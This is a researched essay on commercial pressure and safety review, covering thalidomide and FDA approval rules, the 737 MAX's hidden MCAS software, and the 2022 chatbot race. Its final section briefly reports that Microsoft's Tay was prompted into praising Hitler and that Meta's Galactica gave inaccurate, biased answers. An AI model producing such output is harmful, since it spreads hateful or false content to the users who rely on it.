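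The results also appeared too late to explain the first relaxation by themselves. Israel and colleagues published them in March 1979, some months after the NIH had begun to loosen the rules, although NIH officials may well have heard them early. The agency had other evidence by then. Biologists had shown that bacteria of different species exchange genes in nature, so the barrier that laboratories were crossing was less strict than they had feared. Biologists had also discovered *introns*, stretches of DNA that interrupt most animal genes and that animal cells cut out of the working copy. Bacteria cannot cut them out, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make a working protein in a bacterium.

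The evidence was good enough to justify looser rules for most experiments, and the Asilomar statement had said that the standards should change as assessments of risk did. But the evidence explains why the rules were loosened better than it explains how quickly. Genentech had announced its insulin and signed with Lilly only months before the first relaxation, and a restriction that had few drawbacks in 1974 was now hindering several laboratories' work on a valuable drug. University scientists also disliked the rules, including those without company backing. If the polyoma mice had fallen ill, the same commercial pressure would have met much stronger resistance, but no experiment produced a result that tested this.

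The money grew quickly after that. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. The case concerned one that a General Electric scientist had altered to break down oil. In October Genentech sold a million shares to the public at $35 each, and the price briefly passed $80 on the first day, although the company had no drug on the market.

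Leaders of the main American religious denominations wrote to President Carter that summer to complain that no government body was adequately controlling genetic engineering. Partly because of their letter and the Cline case, the NIH committee later began reviewing experiments that put genes into patients. In April 1982 the NIH simplified its laboratory guidelines again, but kept them binding on the researchers it funded. By then the committee had little say over when bacterial insulin would reach diabetics, because that decision belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, which approved Lilly's product in October 1982.

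## Drug approval in the United States: an independent reviewer, patient protest and fixed deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approved bacterial insulin in 1982, has controlled which new drugs can be sold in the United States since 1938. That year, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Over the next decades, a drug company, dying patients and Congress each pressed the agency to decide faster, with very different results.

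### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

In September 1960 the Merrell company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a German sleeping pill. The drug was already popular in Europe, where many women took it for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

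The agency had 60 days to object to an application. If it did nothing, the drug was approved automatically. Kelsey understood that this had once happened through an oversight. But a reviewer who found an application incomplete could return it with a list of its faults, and the company's next submission started a new 60 days. The law did not limit how often a reviewer could ask for better evidence in this way. According to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), the thalidomide application was returned several times.

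All three people who reviewed the application found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and noticed mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, so their good health proved little. Kelsey thought many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to science. Warsh (2018) stresses this teamwork, which the later legend of Kelsey as a lone heroine leaves out.

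Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their limbs after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it to her in several phone calls. Kelsey asked for more data. In May she wrote to complain that the company had not been forthright, and Murray considered her letter slightly libellous.

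The nerve damage led Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, it might also injure a fetus exposed for up to nine months, and FDA doctors had recently learned that newborns could not break down some drugs. Merrell had studied only women in late pregnancy. It declined to do more studies but offered to print a warning on the label. In September 1961 it brought together doctors who had tested the drug. They criticised the FDA until someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and nobody had the data to answer.

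Merrell had five tons of thalidomide waiting in American warehouses, according to Warsh. Its staff telephoned Kelsey repeatedly and told her they wanted to start selling before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Their more serious argument was that keeping the drug off the market might lead to deaths, because people killed themselves with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, but could survive a large overdose of thalidomide. Kelsey saw a little truth in this, but thought it did not outweigh what was still unknown about the drug.

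On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey was surprised and had not predicted missing arms and legs. She describes her objections as theoretical, based largely on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. They were enough to delay approval because Merrell had to prove the drug was safe, whereas Kehoe had expected critics of leaded petrol to prove it was harmful. The same caution would have delayed a harmless sleeping pill for just as long.

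### The samples, and the law of 1962

The FDA's review kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, but doctors still gave it to patients as part of Merrell's testing. Merrell gave the agency a list of thirty or forty doctors who were testing the drug, but supplied it to more than a thousand. The company told its salesmen that approval was close, and some doctors were told they didn't need to keep records. About 20,000 Americans took the drug, many without knowing it was experimental.

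In December 1961 Merrell warned only a limited group of these doctors. It did not write to all of them until early 1962, and the FDA did not ask for the full list until April. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that the American public learned of the danger only in the summer of 1962, although German and British doctors had suspected it since at least November 1961.

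The FDA found about 17 births affected by thalidomide in the United States, and in about half of these cases the mother had obtained the drug overseas. Kelsey did not claim the count was complete, since nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused. The usual worldwide estimate is about 10,000 affected children. West Germany alone had several thousand, though it had only about a quarter as many births a year as the United States.

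Congress had been arguing over drug reform for five or six years when the news about the samples ended the debate. It passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in 1962. The amendments abolished automatic approval and required doctors to obtain patients' consent to experimental drugs. Under the amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963, a company had to send the FDA its animal data and its plans before testing a drug on people. It also had to name the doctors involved and report alarming side effects immediately.

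The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug worked. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sleeping pill, but it changed the industry more than anything else in the law. Proving effectiveness takes large trials with a comparison group, which can last for years.

### The protest of October 1988

People who developed AIDS in the mid-1980s often died within two years, so many could not expect to live until the trials of a new drug ended. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, some with cardboard tombstones, and police arrested about 175 of them. The main organiser was ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which activists had founded in New York the year before.

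The group wanted patients to get new drugs as soon as early trials had shown basic safety. It asked for trials that admitted women, drug users and people at every stage of infection, and it wanted insurers to pay for experimental treatment. It also demanded an end to trials in which some patients received only a placebo.

The first trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, shows why placebos caused such anger. By the time its monitors stopped it in 1986, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The trial showed that the drug worked, at least for some months, but the 19 had died without receiving it. ACT UP proposed comparing new drugs with existing drugs or with different doses instead, which is harder when no good treatment exists.

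The FDA approved AZT quickly, in March 1987, less than four months after the application. It had already let more than 4,000 patients outside the trial take the drug. For other drugs, much of the delay came before an application reached the agency.

The protesters' central argument was that delaying a drug's approval also kills people. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a month and a new drug would save one in five of them. Six more months of testing would then mean 1,200 preventable deaths. But if the drug doesn't work and its side effects would kill 50 people a month, selling it six months early would kill 300. On these figures, early release saves lives on average only if more than one candidate drug in five works. The dispute was therefore partly about how often promising drugs fail, which was hard to know for a new disease.

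Regulators are usually more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for approving a useful one late. The families of people injured by an approved drug can often name it, while someone who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it. AIDS patients, however, followed the research closely, knew which drugs they were waiting for, and protested outside the agency.

### Three ways to get a drug sooner

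The FDA opened several faster routes between 1987 and 1992.

| Route | Who could get the drug | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment use, 1987 (a form of *expanded access*) | Seriously ill patients outside the trials | Signs from trials that the drug might work |
| Parallel track, used from 1989 and made formal in 1992 | People with HIV who could not join a trial and had no good alternative | Early evidence, while the main trials continued |
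| Accelerated approval, 1992 | Anyone with a prescription | An effect on a measurement likely to predict benefit, followed by further trials |

Ten days after the protest, the agency also published a rule that allowed it to approve drugs for deadly diseases after mid-sized trials, without waiting for the largest ones. The protest cannot have been the only cause. A White House task force on deregulation, led by Vice President George Bush, had asked for such a rule in August, though it had little else in common with the AIDS activists.

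Accelerated approval went furthest, letting the FDA rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure is used in a similar way to indicate the risk of a stroke. For HIV, the first surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A trial can detect a change in CD4 cells within months, while a difference in deaths may take years to appear. In return for early approval, the company had to complete trials that measured the real benefit, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if those trials failed.

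### What faster access achieved

The approval of indinavir is one of the best arguments for fast drug review. Indinavir, a protease inhibitor, blocks an enzyme that HIV needs to make working copies of itself. The FDA approved it in March 1996, 42 days after the application, because it reduced the virus in the blood and raised CD4 counts. A trial of 1,156 patients then confirmed that these measures had correctly predicted a benefit to patients' health. Among patients who took indinavir with two older drugs, 6 per cent developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent of those who took the older drugs alone.

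Annual deaths from HIV in the United States fell from about 43,000 in 1995 to 31,000 in 1996 and 16,500 in 1997. If the whole decline had started six months later, roughly 13,000 more people would have died. That is a generous estimate of the lives the rules saved, since companies had to invent the drugs first, other treatments had also improved, and an ordinary urgent review might have added less than six months. But even a tenth of that number would far exceed the deaths that most drug withdrawals are meant to prevent.

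Surrogates could also mislead. In 1990 the FDA extended the use of AZT to infected people without symptoms, after a trial showed that it slowed the disease over about a year. The Concorde trial then followed 1,749 such people in Britain, Ireland and France. Those who started AZT immediately had higher CD4 counts than those who waited until they fell ill, but they did not live longer. After three years, 92 per cent of those who started immediately and 94 per cent of those who waited were alive.

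Some activists changed their minds about faster approval. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) quotes one who regretted helping to "unleash drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market" without rigorous data on whether they worked. Patients had always needed effective drugs, and by 1994 several of the drugs they had might not work. That year the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to approve the first protease inhibitor without a larger trial.

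### Fees in exchange for deadlines

People also complained about slow reviews of drugs for diseases other than AIDS. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees that the FDA would spend on reviewers, and the FDA agreed to decide on 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for *priority* drugs, which promised a real advance, and 12 months for others. Congress cut the 12-month limit to ten months in 1997. Congress had to renew the law every five years, so if the FDA missed its targets, it could lose the fees and the staff they paid for.

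KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs. Critics of the law objected that this made the agency depend on the companies it was supposed to judge, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

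The extra staff and the deadlines could have opposite effects on safety. More reviewers can examine the same evidence in less time, but a deadline may end a review too soon. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, tried to measure the effect of the deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in March 2008.

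Among the new drugs approved under the deadlines, they compared those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a *black-box warning*, the strongest kind on an American label. The FDA disputed their data, and in July they published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 per cent of the other 226. The gap was wider in the original figures, which were 14 and 3 per cent.

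These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the first group had been as safe as the second, about four of its drugs would have had problems, so the dispute concerned roughly nine additional drugs over about twelve years. Even a few such drugs could matter a great deal. CTV News lists the painkiller Vioxx among the approvals near a deadline, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

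Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, replied that the deadlines were only guidelines and that "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready". The agency also said a senior official had authorised managers earlier that year to miss a deadline when necessary. Carpenter admitted his team had overlooked four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records omitted many more. He also conceded that nobody could point to a particular drug and say two more months would have made the difference.

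### Haste or hard cases?

Reviewers probably take longer over drugs that worry them. Risky drugs might therefore reach the last two months more often than safe ones, and they would have had more problems however long the review lasted.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues reported that the deadlines had changed the timing of approvals, based on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. This sixth-month peak did not exist before 1992.

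They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had about three times the odds of a black-box warning and about seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from 1.5 to about 30 times. They also compared these drugs with ones that took about as long to review before the deadlines existed, and still found a difference. That is their best answer to the objection about hard cases, because slow reviews alone should have produced the same pattern in both periods.

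Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 work and reported clear errors in the data and obvious factors that it had left out. After correcting both, they found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so he was no more neutral than Carpenter. With so few withdrawals, a handful of disputed records can change the result. There is strong evidence that reviewers hurried to meet the deadlines, but only suggestive evidence that this harmed patients.

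Haste most plausibly does harm at the end of a review, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed labels to meet deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee. If the harm arose at this stage, the FDA could have started both tasks earlier and kept most of the time it saved.

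The economists Tomas Philipson and Ernst Berndt, with two colleagues, also estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the user-fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They counted at most 56,000 years lost, even if the law was blamed for all the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under it and later withdrew. Their estimate combines the effects of the extra staff and the deadlines, so it cannot show whether the deadlines were necessary. Carpenter preferred to hire many more full-time reviewers and rely less on deadlines, which anyone designing a review of AI models could also do.

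### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, clears a protein called amyloid that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Once later data were included, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no benefit. About a third of the patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

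The FDA and Biogen worked through the conflicting results together. Internal documents published by House Oversight Democrats describe a "Collaborative Workstream" whose FDA and Biogen leaders were to meet twice a week from July 2019. The same notes call for both speed and scientific rigour. An agency can reasonably help a company understand a confusing trial, but Kelsey, who had kept her distance from Merrell, would have found it harder to reject an analysis she had helped to plan.

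On 6 November 2020 the agency's outside advisers considered whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voted no, and the other was uncertain. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, called for an official investigation of the collaboration. Patients and their families had asked the panel to support approval, and the Alzheimer's Association campaigned for it. The association received a small part of its income from Biogen, but its members had good reason of their own to want a drug, because no new treatment for the disease had reached the American market since 2003.

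The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through the accelerated pathway it had created for AIDS drugs, using reduction in amyloid as the surrogate for clinical benefit. It had not asked its advisory committee about this basis for approval, and an official had told the members the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. Three members resigned. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, FDA reviewers had disputed the committee's conclusions at length in internal documents. Biogen had until 2030 to complete a trial to confirm the benefit.

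Amyloid reduction was a far less reliable surrogate than the ones used for indinavir, because several earlier drugs had reduced amyloid without helping patients. The surrogate later gained some support from lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid. Lecanemab slowed decline by 27 per cent in a trial of about 1,800 people and won full approval in 2023. That result does not show that aducanumab worked, since the two drugs bind to different forms of amyloid.

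Biogen first set the price at $56,000 a year. Several large hospitals declined to use the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans, limited payment to patients in clinical trials. This removed most of the market that FDA approval had created. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab that year and put its resources into lecanemab and other drugs. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. It also ended the confirmatory trial, leaving unanswered the question that the advisers had raised in 2020.

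## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2011 to 2020: a rival's product and delegated safety review

Boeing was hurrying to catch up with a rival when it developed the 737 MAX, and its own staff did much of the government's safety checking. This went further than the Biogen case, where the officials who worked closely with the company were government employees.

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737, a design from the 1960s. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He preferred to build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

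That spring the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. The call changed Boeing's plans, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), citing the New York Times. In July American ordered 260 A320-family aircraft, half of them neos, and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched the re-engined 737 in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496.

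The decision made commercial sense. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. A new design would also have taken longer, and airlines were already signing contracts with Airbus.

### The promise of no simulator training

Airlines that flew the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, wanted their pilots to move to the MAX with as little retraining as possible. Simulator sessions take pilots away from paying flights, and few MAX simulators existed. Boeing therefore aimed to limit the retraining to a computer course of at most 16 hours.

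Boeing made a financial commitment to this aim in December 2011, when it agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders by early 2017 and an option on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so it could have afforded the discount. But it had made the same promise in its marketing to other airlines, some of which might have bought from Airbus instead.

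Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, before the FAA had decided the question. The FAA provisionally agreed in August 2016 and estimated that the computer course would take about two hours. In March 2017 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulators. He later persuaded one foreign airline not to use them.

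The promise also affected the design. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The rules allowed exemptions when a change was impractical, and Boeing discussed in an internal presentation how to structure the "cost story" for the regulator.

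### How the flight-control software worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions, this tended to push the nose up. If the nose rises too far, the wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle and lose lift, which pilots call a *stall*. The 737 measures this angle, called the *angle of attack*, with a sensor on each side of the fuselage.

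Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked in four steps.

1. During manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, the flight computer read the angle of attack from one of the two sensors.
2. If the angle was too steep, the computer moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on their control columns.
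4. If the sensor still showed a steep angle a few seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The software acted only when it detected both a steep angle of attack and a high *g-force*, the heaviness people feel in a tight turn. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the two managers in charge of the MAX approved a stronger version. It could move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, so two movements in a row could take the stabiliser almost to its limit. Slow flight does not produce high g-forces, so Boeing dropped that condition, which meant a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

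The aircraft already had a second angle-of-attack sensor. Comparing the two sensors would not have shown which was wrong, but MCAS could have been designed to switch off when they disagreed. Boeing did not think this was necessary because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation, for which federal guidance allowed four seconds. Boeing therefore did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and it did not repeat its failure analysis after making the system stronger.

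Pilots were supposed to be the safeguard, but Boeing did not tell them that MCAS existed. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that if they called it new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Within hours of approving the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

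### Boeing employees as the FAA's reviewers

*Delegated review* is safety checking that a regulator hands to the company that makes the product. The FAA authorised certain Boeing employees to act on its behalf and confirm that the aircraft's systems and designs met federal requirements. Boeing still paid and managed these *authorised representatives*. (AI companies also assess their own models, usually without a regulator to report to.)

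Delegation has practical advantages, because the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could never hire enough specialists to check every part. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became far safer. But the arrangement depends on representatives reporting their concerns, and in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

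Several people inside Boeing noticed the problems that later contributed to the crashes.

| Date | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, and at least four representatives knew, but investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA |
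| December 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised the danger of faulty readings, and an engineer asked about repeated activation | Colleagues dismissed both concerns, and the representative did not inform the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | A representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash |

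The representatives had not necessarily broken any rule. Boeing had no legal duty to report the simulator result, for example. The people who understood the danger could not stop the redesign. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the managers who could have stopped it, but he approved the stronger version of MCAS. He told investigators that he had not known about the simulator result, the single sensor or the repeated activation.

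The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. The agency never finished that review, but a draft found no breach of its regulations. An international panel of aviation authorities also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed designs. Under that process, reviewers assessed each change separately and neglected how the changes worked together. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the report's account of the warnings rests largely on Boeing's emails and documents.

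### Four months between the crashes

On 28 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS began to push its nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, with a different crew flying, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

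Boeing sent advice to pilots on 6 November, and the FAA made it an emergency order the next day. Both described how to respond if the plane's nose pitched down by itself, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named the system in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

According to FlightGlobal, the FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December and estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses for other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

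The FAA kept the MAX in service while Boeing rewrote the software. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision to Congress. Aerospace America reports that the agency had considered its emergency order sufficient. The FAA also said at the time that it lacked the data to justify a grounding.

By the FAA's numbers, the risk of waiting a few months was small. If the fleet averaged half its full size over the 45 years, the forecast amounts to one crash per 7,000 aircraft-years (one aircraft flying for one year is one aircraft-year). About 300 aircraft flying from 3 December until 10 March would complete 80 aircraft-years, with about a 1 per cent chance of a crash.

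But the forecast fitted poorly with what had already happened. The MAX had flown only about 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. If the forecast had been right, the chance of a crash so early would have been only about 2 per cent. A rough calculation, using the later estimate that each grounded MAX cost American Airlines $50,000 a day, shows that the case for grounding depended heavily on which crash rate officials believed.

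| | Rate in the FAA's forecast | Rate from the aircraft's record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per aircraft-year | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 150 |
| Expected crashes, 3 December to 10 March | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths, at 190 per crash | 2 | 100 |
| Airline losses per death avoided by grounding | About $700 million | About $14 million |

One crash is too little evidence to establish the true crash rate, which could have been several times lower than the record suggested. The emergency order may also have reduced the danger. Officials could therefore have decided in good faith not to ground the plane in December, but they needed a good reason to trust a forecast that the first crash had already made doubtful. A National Academies panel later reviewed the FAA's method and recommended 13 improvements. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737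 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss the December analysis with the panel.

In December Boeing also acknowledged to the FAA that it had not reassessed possible failures after strengthening MCAS. It admitted that it had never used a simulator to test how pilots would cope with the combination of failures and cockpit warnings that could accompany a false activation. These admissions weakened the main argument for keeping the fleet in the air, because the emergency order relied on pilots to respond correctly. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the crash forecast.

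On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the order required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. The power came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

### The grounding and the courts

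China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union and Canada soon did the same. The FAA followed on 13 March. The two crashes had killed 346 people, and a diver had died while searching for the Lion Air victims.

The American grounding lasted 20 months, until 18 November 2020, though many people had expected a quick software fix. Inspectors found further safety problems, and regulators abroad made their own decisions about when the aircraft could return. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. In January 2020 Boeing also recommended simulator training. By then it put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, about 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest.

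The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. A jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged, in 2022. In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

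In 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under the new deal, Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on safety and compliance, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, though he thought the deal failed to hold the company accountable. On 31 March 2026 an appeals court refused to reopen the case. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that dozens of families had asked the court to reopen it, while Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 others supported the deal.

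Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. Some families have also sued for damages, and an Illinois jury awarded one of them $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

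### Was competition the cause?

Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have built a new aircraft, which would not have needed MCAS as it existed on the MAX. But this does not show that competition made the crashes likely, because Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable disaster. Boeing's engineers knew a safer way to build MCAS, since an earlier version on a military tanker compared two sensors. Using both sensors on the MAX would not have required a new aircraft or, by itself, simulator training.

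A new aircraft might also have had serious faults. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787, an entirely new design, in 2013 after two battery incidents. American accident investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that FAA oversight was inadequate, and they criticised the authorised representatives for missing the problems. This supports the view that poor engineering and weak review were enough to cause a disaster.

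That view does not explain why Boeing hid MCAS from pilots and played it down to the FAA. Boeing's own records show that its reasons were commercial. It wanted to avoid extra certification work, and it had promised airlines an aircraft that needed no simulator training. Competition therefore explains the secrecy much better than it explains the single sensor. The secrecy mattered because Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to correct the software when it went wrong.

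Boeing's financial interest did not clearly favour secrecy either. Paying Southwest the full $400 million would have been worthwhile if simulator training had reduced the chance of a $19 billion loss by just over two percentage points. Lost sales to other airlines would have raised the cost of that choice, perhaps several times over. But Boeing's managers could not weigh the choice without knowing that one of their own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and Teal said nobody had told him.

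## AI chatbots, 2022 to 2025: one release that set the pace for rivals

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a new product ready before any rival had launched one, unlike Boeing, which hurried because Airbus had already launched a competing aircraft. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic the year before, and it had about 50 staff. It had just trained Claude, a *chatbot*, an AI model that people talk to in ordinary written language. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing Claude internally because he feared that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race he had feared began.

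"I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told TIME in 2024, but he added that it was "not totally clear-cut". The magazine thought the decision to wait had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he later called it "very commercially expensive". Amodei himself is the source for his motives, and his company benefits from a reputation for caution. But Anthropic did give up a lead by not releasing Claude until March 2023. Waiting postponed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI could start one at any time.

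### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022, calling it a research preview. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had worried that a rival might release a chatbot first. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told its reporters that the technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta already had.

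Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had given the public only a limited version. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, Entrepreneur reported. Other companies had released chatbots and soon withdrawn them. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in less than a day, after users prompted it to praise Hitler. In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, which summarised scientific research, after three days of criticism for inaccurate and biased answers.

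Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable for a harmful answer. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed as co-leader of its ethical AI team, argued that the company had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. If she was right, Google was likely to stay cautious only until waiting began to cost it money.

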